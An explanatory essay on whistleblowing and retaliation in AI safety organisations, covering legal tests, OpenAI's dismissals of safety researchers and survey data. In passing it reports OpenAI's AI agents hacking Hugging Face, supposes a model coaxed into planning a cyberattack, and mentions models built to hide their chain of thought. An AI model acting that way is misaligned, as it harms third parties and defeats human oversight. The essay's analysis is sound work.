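# Fear of retaliation among critics inside AI safety organisations

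## Who reports, to whom, and what they risk

People who work in or close to AI companies are often the first to see that a system is dangerous, or that a company has described it wrongly. Whistleblowing means telling someone who may be able to act. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones who know enough to identify its risks. Some of these people say nothing because they expect retaliation, which is harm done to someone for reporting or objecting.

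Fear of retaliation among AI safety critics drew wide attention in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers. They say OpenAI punished them for speaking out on safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). By the end of that month, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives had asked the company to protect its whistleblowers (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026).

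### What counts as whistleblowing

*Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management scholars Near and Miceli, proposed perhaps the most common research definition of whistleblowing. Under this definition, whistleblowing occurs when current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to people or organisations that may be able to act. The word "illegitimate" extends the definition well beyond crime to whatever members think the organisation has no right to do, and Near and Miceli accept that this judgement lies with the observer. They also assume that the whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice alone.

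Ordinary disagreement falls outside the definition. An engineer who argues in a meeting for a larger safety budget is commenting on a decision the company is entitled to make, and Near and Miceli treat such suggestions as a different form of dissent. The engineer is still an internal critic, a term that covers anyone with inside knowledge who objects to the organisation's conduct, whether or not they raise the objection outside the organisation.

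Leaking means passing on confidential information without permission, whether it exposes wrongdoing or only a product plan. One act can therefore be both a leak and whistleblowing, and people often dispute which word applies. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

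Resignation in protest is a separate case. Near and Miceli borrow the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (speaking up). They class whistleblowing as voice, so quitting silently doesn't count. Jacob Coxon combined exit and voice when he resigned from the AI company Anthropic in 2026 and warned publicly that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity, as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* recounts. But he was warning about the direction of a whole field more than disclosing one practice, so the 1985 definition fits only loosely. *The Sound of Silence*, a Canadian review of the research, acknowledges that the line between whistleblowing and other acts is often thin, because it depends on the kind of act reported and the motive others see in the person reporting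 it.

### One concern and its possible recipients

Suppose that a company tests a new model before release and finds that, with some coaxing, the model will plan a damaging cyberattack. The company adds safeguards that its own testers think weak. It then releases the model with a published safety report that leaves the test out. One of the testers notices. (The case is invented, though it stays close to a hypothetical that Bullock and Arnold use.)

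She can ask her manager why the test is missing. There may be a good answer, such as a flaw in the test. Her manager knows who she is, and so does anyone the manager consults. At this point she mostly risks informal losses, such as interesting assignments, a favourable review or a place in the next meeting. It is unclear whether Near and Miceli would call this whistleblowing, since they look for a complaint to someone other than, or in addition to, the immediate supervisor. Going round the chain of command challenges the organisation's authority structure, which they believe is why organisations dislike it so much. They add that a report to anyone may be threatening enough, because it shows that somebody knows about the problem.

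An internal hotline takes reports by telephone or web form, often anonymously. The compliance staff or outside firm that runs it may never learn who made a report. But investigating the report means asking about its subject, and if that is a missing test that six people ran, there are six candidates. Anonymous reports may also carry less weight. Open punishment is only part of what people expect if they use such channels. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AI employee who, in an anonymous survey, anticipated "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

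An employee might report to the board because directors can overrule executives. But a director who wants to check her claim will probably have to ask the executives or company lawyers who approved the safety report. Her name, or enough detail to guess it, can then reach senior people who can fire her.

Even if a regulator's officials keep the tester's name secret, their questions may identify her, because few people could have told them what to ask. She also has to find the right regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act provides a right to complain to a market surveillance authority. In the United States the choice is less obvious. OpenAI employees who complained in July 2024 about the company's restrictive agreements framed the matter as a breach of securities law, which the Securities and Exchange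 Commission (SEC) enforces. Another employee in the survey that Wilson and colleagues quote knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. The tester therefore has to worry about a lawsuit as well as her job, even if the company would lose the case.

Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofits METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, test a developer's models or examine its safety practices. Their staff would understand the missing test at once. But they see internal material only with the company's permission, and the company usually knows which employees deal with them. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI fired, had been the technical contact for an inquiry by METR and Redwood into a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. He says OpenAI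 told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, and gave no details. OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary in support of AI whistleblowers, treat the firings as punishment for the kind of contact that OpenAI had just promised to expand. The public evidence does not settle which account is right. Even with permission to talk to an evaluator, the tester may not know the limits of that permission.

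A journalist can keep a tester's name from the public and, if both are careful, from the company, but the company will still see the story. After the news site The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's latest model in September 2026, OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. A tester who goes to the press risks dismissal and a claim for breach of contract, and has less legal protection than on any other route. Bullock and Arnold note that even the main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would probably not protect disclosures to the media. Some insiders would still go to the press. One respondent in the same employee survey thought that anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for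 urgent and significant concerns.

People often try several recipients in turn, and the order affects who can identify them. De Maria (2008), in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, describes Susan Ray, who reported a nurse colleague internally at a Canadian hospital without result, went to the profession's regulator and then faced her colleagues' anger. If a tester at an AI safety organisation has already complained to her manager, she is the obvious suspect when a regulator calls or an article appears, however carefully she hid her name the second time. The usual advice to raise a problem internally first therefore makes a later anonymous report easier to trace.

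### The organisations and the people inside them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The field also includes evaluators, small research organisations and individual researchers who live on grants. Here, an insider is anyone whose work has given them inside knowledge of one of these organisations.

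Employees of frontier developers have the most direct knowledge and usually the most money at stake. Safety researchers among them are in an odd position because finding faults is their job. Near and Miceli describe auditors in a similar position, where the organisation may officially require them to report wrongdoing while colleagues press them to keep quiet. They cite a US Defense Department auditor who said his employer transferred him against his will after he reported that an aircraft-parts contractor was overpricing. Former employees have no job to lose, but they may still hold shares and be bound by contracts.

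Contractors often do the testing and auditing of AI systems, as Wilson and colleagues point out, and a company can stop hiring a contractor without dismissing anyone. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer but have another employer. In autumn 2026 Anthropic announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access", including office space and internal tools, and said that its employees should share information with them except in certain categories such as model architectures. These evaluators can lose their access, and so can their organisation. They are also hard to classify as recipients of disclosures. Wilson and colleagues divide disclosures into those made to the employer, to government and to everyone else. An employee who reports a concern to an embedded evaluator is, strictly, making the third kind of disclosure, even if the two work in the same office.

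Small research organisations may have no hotline or compliance staff, and the director who receives a complaint may be its subject. Grantees depend on funders to renew their grants and may not count as members of any organisation, so the 1985 definition and many laws may not cover them.

### Why AI differs from accounting fraud

An accountant who finds invented revenue at a listed company is in a frightening position, but the rules are well established. Inventing revenue is illegal, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, forbids retaliation against employees who report it. The SEC also pays for useful tips. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold put these payments at more than $2.2 billion since 2012.

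The tester may be unable to name any law that her company broke. Bullock and Arnold say it is "highly uncertain" whether the conduct in their similar case is illegal, and Bommasani and colleagues note that a company can break its own safety policy by releasing a model without breaking any existing law. In a 2024 open letter, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. California has since passed a law with protections for AI whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The federal bill was still pending in November 2026, according to *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*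 (Legal 500, 2026).

Some lawyers have tried to close the gap by treating a broken safety promise as deception of investors. But Wilson and colleagues point out that if a company built something dangerous without having promised anything, its staff would have no deception to report.

A second difficulty is that the proof of a danger may be in the same documents as the design of a frontier model, which is among a developer's most valuable secrets. Account books are confidential too, but outside auditors routinely read them. Wilson and colleagues think companies overstate the risk to trade secrets, since the result of a safety test need not be a trade secret even where the method is. That seems right when the tester says only that a test took place and the model did badly, but it helps less once somebody asks for proof.

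Critics also face a small job market. A specialist in the safety of frontier models has only a handful of possible employers, whose staff know one another, so a bad reputation could spread quickly. For example, before Korbak and his colleague Mikita Balesni joined OpenAI, they led a 2025 paper whose co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. But these specialists are also scarce, which works in the insider's favour. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies worry about losing staff who come to see them as the bad guys, and Near and Miceli expect an organisation to punish someone less readily when it depends on them. The balance between these two pressures probably differs a good deal between well-known and junior researchers.

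AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, which employees of a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges or permits it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of vested equity (shares he had already earned) at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He could not have known that OpenAI would back down, which it did after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

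Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns. A research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Both statements could be true, since people can fear a punishment that nobody intends to impose. They can also underestimate a real risk. When an insider stays silent from fear, it remains unclear whether the fear is accurate, whether the person would have stayed silent anyway because they thought a report would change nothing, and what would change the fear.

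## What counts as retaliation, and how it is told apart from discipline

Nobody can say whether a fear of retaliation is accurate without a way to recognise retaliation, which is hard to do. A company may fire a safety researcher for passing its designs to a rival, and complaints the researcher made a month earlier don't make the dismissal unfair. A company may also fire a researcher for complaining and cite a leak as the reason. The two cases look much the same from outside, because in both a researcher complained and lost their job a few weeks later.

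Lawyers call a dismissal an adverse action, a term that covers the harm whatever its cause. It is retaliation only if the employer dismissed the person because they had reported or objected to something. American employment law has a fairly standard test for this, which is useful even when nobody sues because it breaks the question of whether a dismissal was retaliation into smaller questions that can be answered with evidence.

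### The four elements

To win a retaliation claim, an employee generally has to show that she did something the law protects, that her employer knew about it, and that the employer took an adverse action against her at least partly because of it.

In the invented example used earlier, a tester finds that her company has left an alarming test out of its safety report. She complains to her manager. Six weeks later the company fires her, citing two missed deadlines.

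An employee's complaint counts as a protected act only if a statute covers both the kind of concern she raised and the kind of recipient she took it to, and many statutes cover only reports of illegal conduct. The legal meaning of retaliation is therefore narrower than the ordinary one. Most American employers need no good reason to dismiss people, so if no statute protects her complaint, her employer might fire her for it, admit this openly and still break no law.

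She can easily show that her manager knew about her complaint, because she made it in person. Had she used an anonymous hotline, the company could answer that nobody knew who had complained, and she would have to prove that someone had guessed. Anonymity makes retaliation less likely, but harder to prove if it happens. In a large organisation, the person who signs the dismissal may know nothing of the complaint, and may be relying in good faith on a bad review from a manager who resented the complaint.

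Dismissal, demotion and pay cuts are plainly adverse actions. A court would not count being snubbed at lunch as one. Much of what insiders fear falls between these extremes.

The remaining element, causation, is the hardest to settle from outside. The tester believes the company fired her for the complaint, while the company cites the deadlines, which she did miss.

### Signs of pretext

A pretext is a stated reason for an adverse action that is not the real one. Managers seldom put the real reason in writing, so an employee usually has to argue from circumstances, starting with timing. If the tester's reviews were good until she complained and bad afterwards, the change needs explaining. But it helps the company if her manager had written to her about the deadlines before she mentioned the missing test.

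Being fired soon after raising a concern is weaker evidence of retaliation for safety researchers than for most people. An accountant might raise one serious concern in a career. A researcher whose job is to find faults may raise one every week, so whenever the company fires her, for whatever reason, she will have objected to something recently.

A change in the employer's stated reason can also suggest retaliation. Suppose the company tells the tester that she missed deadlines, tells a regulator that it cut her post to save money, and tells a court that she was rude to colleagues. Each could be true, but an employer that had a sufficient reason when it fired her could normally have given it then. A vague explanation that later becomes more detailed is less suspicious, because companies have ordinary motives for saying little about someone they have just fired, such as protecting the person's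 privacy and avoiding a defamation claim.

The best evidence is usually how the company treated other employees. If five testers missed the same deadlines and only the one who had complained lost her job, the missed deadlines can't be the whole explanation. But the employer holds the personnel files, and an employee may have to sue to see them.

Even a true accusation can be a pretext, if the company would have ignored the same violation by anyone else. Most people eventually break some rule about documents, expenses or messaging apps, so a manager who wants to get rid of a critic can search until they find a violation.

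### Who has to prove what

Evidence in these disputes is often incomplete, so it matters a great deal which side has the burden of proof. Under a test that American courts have long applied to many employment claims, the employer only has to offer a lawful reason for its action, and the employee must then prove that the reason is a pretext.

Section 1102.6 of California's Labor Code is more favourable to whistleblowers. The employee must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the adverse action, though it need not have been the only or main factor. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report. That standard is stricter than "more likely than not" but less strict than the criminal standard, beyond reasonable doubt.

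Some courts kept using the older test until the California Supreme Court rejected it in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* in 2022. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, reported that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong shade so that PPG wouldn't have to buy it back from a retailer. PPG fired him, citing his performance, and a federal trial court ruled against him because he hadn't shown that this reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that he didn't have to show pretext.

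Under the older test, the tester, who did miss her deadlines, would have to persuade a court that they were a cover story. Under section 1102.6 she can accept that they played a part. If a manager's email shows that her complaint also played a part, the company has to prove that it would have fired her over the deadlines alone, perhaps by naming people it fired for the same thing who had never complained. The company then has to produce the evidence about other employees that she had struggled to get.

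In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that a whistleblower suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not also have to prove that the employer acted with "retaliatory intent". Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, had told his supervisor that colleagues on a trading desk were pressing him to slant his research, and UBS fired him in 2012. Murray had to show that his report contributed to the dismissal. UBS then faced the same clear-and-convincing burden that employers face in California.

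The ruling fits how retaliation probably often works. A manager may feel no malice and sincerely conclude that someone who took a problem outside the team is hard to trust. After *Murray*, that sincerity is no defence for the company if the manager stopped trusting the employee because of a protected report. It may well be a defence if the law didn't protect the report, or if the manager lost trust for some other reason. But the ruling came twelve years after Murray's dismissal, so it offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to speak up.

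### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. *OpenAI #8*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the fuller account Aschenbrenner later gave on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Aschenbrenner had written a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop others from stealing its models and research secrets, and had shared it with members of the board. He says OpenAI formally warned him for sharing it, and later told him that the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure.

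If Aschenbrenner's account is right, it is unusually strong evidence on causation. An employer that says this has more or less admitted that the memo contributed, and can't easily argue that the leak alone would have led to his firing. But the only public account of the conversation is his. thezvi, a frequent critic of the company, calls his claim credible in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It is also uncertain whether the memo was a protected act. Weak security is a danger, perhaps a serious one for a company with such valuable secrets, but it isn't necessarily illegal.

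The second dismissal came in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior executive, within weeks of her objecting to a planned "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

Here the employer's reason is a discrimination complaint, rather than anything to do with information or loyalty. An employer has to take such a complaint seriously, even when it concerns an executive who has objected to a product. But a complaint like this would also make an effective pretext, because the company can decline to give details out of respect for the person who complained. The case is hard for outsiders to judge because it isn't public whether the male employee came forward before or after her objections,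 who investigated, or what OpenAI had done about similar complaints against other executives.

Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost no one can prove her firing was retaliation. That seems right, but because the same facts are missing, outsiders can't show that it was ordinary discipline either. In her case too, the law may not protect every objection. A concern about children's safety could involve a breach of the law, but most statutes probably don't cover an argument that a lawful product is unwise.

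### The leak inquiry of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang were pressing OpenAI on different safety issues. Hindustan Times gives the fullest account of what followed.

Balesni wanted AI companies to preserve the chain of thought, the written reasoning that lets people follow how a model reached a decision. In August he and colleagues drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models that hide it. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had drafted a similar one. Balesni says he discussed his version with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about the proposal.

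Korbak, as the contact for METR's Hugging Face inquiry, argued internally that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to be sure outside groups couldn't see the company's intellectual property. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help parse the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

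Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety research can catch up.

OpenAI told staff it was investigating leaks within weeks of The Information's 1 September article about the Astra model. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. On the unlocked phones, they found that some of the researchers had set those chats to auto-delete. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

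Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny being the source. They add that they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

OpenAI gave Korbak and Balesni different reasons, by their own accounts. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, after which a security guard took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He has also said the breach of trust was dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". Balesni says OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" and implied he had leaked intellectual property. Both men say company leaders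 also cited the disappearing messages.

Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting work. She says she had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier and that IT failed to do so. The executive's messages arrived unmarked among her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

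### Testing OpenAI's explanation

Two of the four elements are hardly in dispute. OpenAI knew the three researchers were critics. Balesni had posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal in a Slack channel that included the chief scientist, and had written publicly that he thought AI more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Dismissal is an adverse action by any definition. But it is unclear whether the researchers did anything a statute protects. They argued for safer designs and wider access, and none has publicly claimed to have reported a violation of the law.

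The timing is consistent with both retaliation and discipline. OpenAI fired them on 1 October, less than three weeks after its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Balesni says that in his last week he asked colleagues why the company was still haggling with auditors over small improvements in access, and that nobody had a good answer (quoted in full in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). But the leak inquiry also came just before the dismissals, and would explain the date even if OpenAI did not object to their views.

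The company had tolerated a lot of criticism before then. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Hundreds of other OpenAI employees signed the July petition for pacing, as Wang did, so her signature alone can't explain why she lost her job. This doesn't rule out retaliation, because a company may tolerate public criticism and still punish an employee for helping an outside auditor see more than its executives would like.

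OpenAI's public account has changed less than its critics suggest, but it has given little detail. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the company's first statement, which accused the three of breaking policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive company information. OpenAI later told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not link the firings to the communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 9 October that it had acted after "a thorough investigation". According to thezvi, OpenAI also said that the researchers' statements left out a further breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company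 gave no more specific reason for the firings.

OpenAI has mostly repeated and enlarged one accusation rather than replacing it with another. The larger discrepancy is between what it has said in public and what the researchers say they heard in private. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no reason other than the way he communicated with METR, while the company says the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. Wang says the company complained that she had opened the executive's email, but an OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with what she read, but she says she shared it with nobody. These discrepancies are evidence of pretext, but they depend on the researchers' memory of conversations. The researchers say OpenAI gave them nothing in writing.

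Outsiders could learn the most from how OpenAI treated its other employees, but almost nothing about that is public. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If he is right, others at OpenAI probably use them too, and some may have used them to talk to outside researchers. OpenAI says Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the sole reason for the firings. It has not said whether anyone who did the same kept their job.

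The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI calls them "clear policies". Korbak and colleagues reply that the company was writing policy during the Hugging Face investigation, and that employees can't know what is allowed if normal conduct can become a firing offence within a month. This seems like the easiest part of the dispute to resolve, because OpenAI could publish the rules it says the researchers broke without revealing anything about the evidence against them.

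An innocent explanation fits most of the known facts. Some OpenAI staff had complained for years that security was too lax, and in August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to an anonymous source in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. A company already worried about security might lose trust in employees if it discovered a leak, suspected an outsider, and found that they had been talking to him in messages it could no longer read. This could happen even if none of them had leaked anything. thezvi, who clearly sides with the researchers, accepts that OpenAI could have good reasons that it cannot easily share.

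But that account doesn't quite clear OpenAI, because the three had to deal with outsiders for their work. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak says. If the company stopped trusting him because of contact it had assigned him, it punished him for safety work, whatever a court would call it, but if the reason was that he hid part of that contact, the dismissal looks more like discipline. The published evidence doesn't show which happened, and the answer may well be different for Wang than for the two men.

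### What has happened since

Outsiders cannot easily check the researchers' claim that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. thezvi observes that current employees have not commented. They might be silent because they are frightened, because they think the firings were fair, or because lawyers told them to keep quiet. The researchers asked OpenAI to spell out how its staff may work with outside safety groups. In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

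House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman on 29 October, calling the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that the letter contains 11 sets of questions, to be answered by 13 November. The lawmakers ask what the researchers shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them. They also ask whether the company has fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. It would also help to know whether OpenAI kept anyone who broke the same rules but had not criticised the company.

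No reply from OpenAI appears to have become public by late November 2026, nor any lawsuit, official finding or settlement over the dismissals. California did sue OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack, which the state's attorney general blamed on an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety (Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026)). The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*), not retaliation. The case might still produce evidence about how OpenAI handled internal warnings, but the court does not need to decide why the company fired three people.

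OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in November, under rules that limit which employees some of the assessors can talk to freely, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Harms that leave no record

A dismissal at least has a date. Many of the harms that critics expect don't, and the legal test copes badly with them.

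A stalled promotion is the clearest example. The tester complains in March, and in September her manager promotes somebody else. The manager may have marked her down as difficult, but she may also have been the weaker candidate, or one of four good candidates for a single post. She can point only to the lack of a decision in her favour, and the manager himself may not know how much the complaint influenced him.

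Losing access can do more damage in AI than in most fields. A safety researcher needs to use unreleased models, read training data and sit in on the discussions where staff decide what to test. If she loses this access, she keeps her salary and title but can no longer do much of her work or see the problems she might report. The company can usually justify the change on security grounds, because limiting access to those who need it is sound practice. A bad motive would show only in the pattern of who lost access, for instance if everyone on a team kept it except the person who had complained.

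Rumours are harder still, because the target may never hear them. Korbak and colleagues write that people at OpenAI were circulating an allegation about a shared board-level memo. They say that the company had never raised it with them and that it rests on a mistake. Wang says that employees were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. It isn't public who started these rumours, and colleagues will speculate about a sudden dismissal without prompting from management. But the subject of a rumour can't answer it the way someone accused in a formal process usually can.

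A bad reference works in a similar way. In a field with a handful of employers, a former manager can harm a candidate's chances in a short phone call by sounding lukewarm, or by calling her brilliant but hard to manage. The company tells her that another applicant was a better fit and has no reason to say more, so she has no document to show a court. She may also suspect a bad reference where there was none, especially after a dismissal that made the news.

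Each of these harms may be too small or uncertain for a court to treat as an adverse action, but together they can end a career. They also create a problem for fair-minded employers, because a manager who passed over a critic for good reasons has little evidence to prove it, and the critic may see every later disappointment as punishment. Researchers who ask people whether they have suffered retaliation will therefore count some ordinary bad luck as retaliation and miss some punishments that the victims never found out about.

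## How often retaliation follows a report

Published estimates of how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation range from about a fifth to more than four fifths. The estimate from the study aimed most directly at AI policy, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), falls in between. The study uses 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

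Between 57% and 67% of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The most common forms were harassment, in at least eight cases, and unjust dismissal, in at least six. Four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57% of the whistleblowers and helped those of 17% to 30%. Erin Brockovich, who exposed the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, earned $2.5 million from the settlement and became a well-known clean-water activist, but she had never worked for the company.

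The figures are ranges because the public record has gaps. Retaliation clearly happened in 17 of the 30 cases, and the sources are unclear about another three. Those three are counted as no retaliation in the lower figure and as retaliation in the higher one. The range doesn't include sampling error. Even if the two lists were a fair sample of all whistleblowers, there are so few cases that chance could easily move the result by 15 percentage points in either direction.

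Beri and Baker also recorded the obstacles to reporting. Social pressure, such as working somewhere that strongly discourages whistleblowing, was present in 14 cases, fear of retaliation in 13, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in 12. Five people worried about legal consequences, and two about possible harm to the organisation. These are minimum counts, because the researchers could not always tell whether an obstacle was present. Fear of retaliation was unclear in another 12 cases and could be ruled out in only five. The sample consists of famous whistleblowers, all of whom reported despite these obstacles, so it leaves out anyone whom fear stopped from reporting.

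Only four of the 30 (13%) sought anonymity. Beri and Baker attribute this partly to the lists, since a story with a named source is more likely to become famous. They suggest that the sample may be less distorted in other respects, because some of its patterns match studies without a bias towards famous cases. But the patterns they cite, that whistleblowers turn to outside recipients as time goes on and often have moral motives, can't be used to check the retaliation rate.

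### Surveys of ordinary employees

A survey can avoid the bias towards famous cases by asking a random sample of employees whether they have seen wrongdoing, whether they reported it and what happened next. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, has run several such surveys. Its report *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) covers a 2010 survey that more than 40,000 federal employees answered.

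About 11% of the agency employees surveyed had seen illegal or wasteful activity in their agency during the previous year, and roughly two thirds of those had reported it to someone. Of the people who reported, 42.5% said that others had identified them as the source. Of those identified, 21.6% said they had received a reprisal, 13.3% said they had been threatened with one, 44% said that nothing had happened to them, and 7% said that management had given them credit.

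A higher share, 36.2%, said yes when the Board asked more broadly whether management had taken or threatened "some type of reprisal" in the past 12 months. The answers had been similar in 1992, when 18.7% of identified reporters described an actual reprisal and 36.9% said yes to the broader question. In a 1980 survey, 55% of identified reporters believed that nothing had happened to them as a result of reporting, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984).

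All these rates describe people whose identity was known. If reporters whose identity was not known suffered no reprisals, the 2010 rate among all reporters was only about 9%. That figure probably understates the risk of making a serious complaint, because managers sometimes guess who complained. The survey also listed telling a friend or co-worker as a way of reporting, and people who did only that ran little risk.

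In Australia, a national research project called Whistling While They Work asked public employees about some 39 kinds of wrongdoing. Respondents chose the most serious one they had seen in the past two years and said whether they had formally reported it. Of those who had, 22% said managers or co-workers treated them badly, and the rest said they were treated well or no differently, according to Queensland's Crime and Corruption Commission (2007). The project's leader, A J Brown, called the figure "still too high" but lower than expected. A critical blog post, *The mistreatment of whistleblowers* (2011), objects that the rate will be higher for people who report wrongdoing by the organisation itself. That seems likely, since an agency may be much more grateful for a report that a clerk is stealing than for one that its director has misled the public.

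A second Australian project, which Brown, Lawrence and colleagues (2019) summarise in *Clean as a whistle*, also covered companies and non-profits. It drew on 17,778 people in 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand. Third Sector's *An overwhelming 81 per cent of whistleblowers face negative repercussions* reports that 42% of whistleblowers in the project said they were treated unfairly, and 81.6% had faced negative repercussions of some kind. The larger figure includes stress and isolation, according to the magazine HRM, and someone can suffer both even if nobody punishes them.

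The earlier Australian project found a bad-treatment rate of 22%, and the later one found about 42%. But in an account published by IBAC, the anti-corruption commission of the state of Victoria, the researchers write that mistreatment of public-sector whistleblowers "appears to have changed little" over the decade. If so, the difference comes mostly from how the two projects chose and questioned people.

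American workers in general reported retaliation at a rate close to the lower figures. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said they had experienced retaliation, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. That was 46% more than in 2009, which implies a rate of about 15% that year.

### Fraud cases and lawsuits

Retaliation rates are much higher among people who helped expose major frauds. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought the fraud to light in 27 cases, ten of them anonymously. In 14 of the 17 cases with a named whistleblower (82%), that person lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities cut.

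The researchers' list of cases shows that not all 14 were clear examples of retaliation. One is Weston Smith, a vice president of the healthcare company HealthSouth, who, among other consequences, received a 27-month prison sentence. Another is Carl Vogel, the new chief executive of ICG, who resigned soon after forcing the company to reveal its problems and was running a different company within a year. However, the 14 do not include the finance chief of JDN Realty, who won $2.3 million after suing for wrongful dismissal.

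Five of the 17 sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues say it is unclear whether they were fired for complaining internally or went public in revenge for a dismissal unrelated to the fraud. A dismissal of the second kind would still count towards the 82%.

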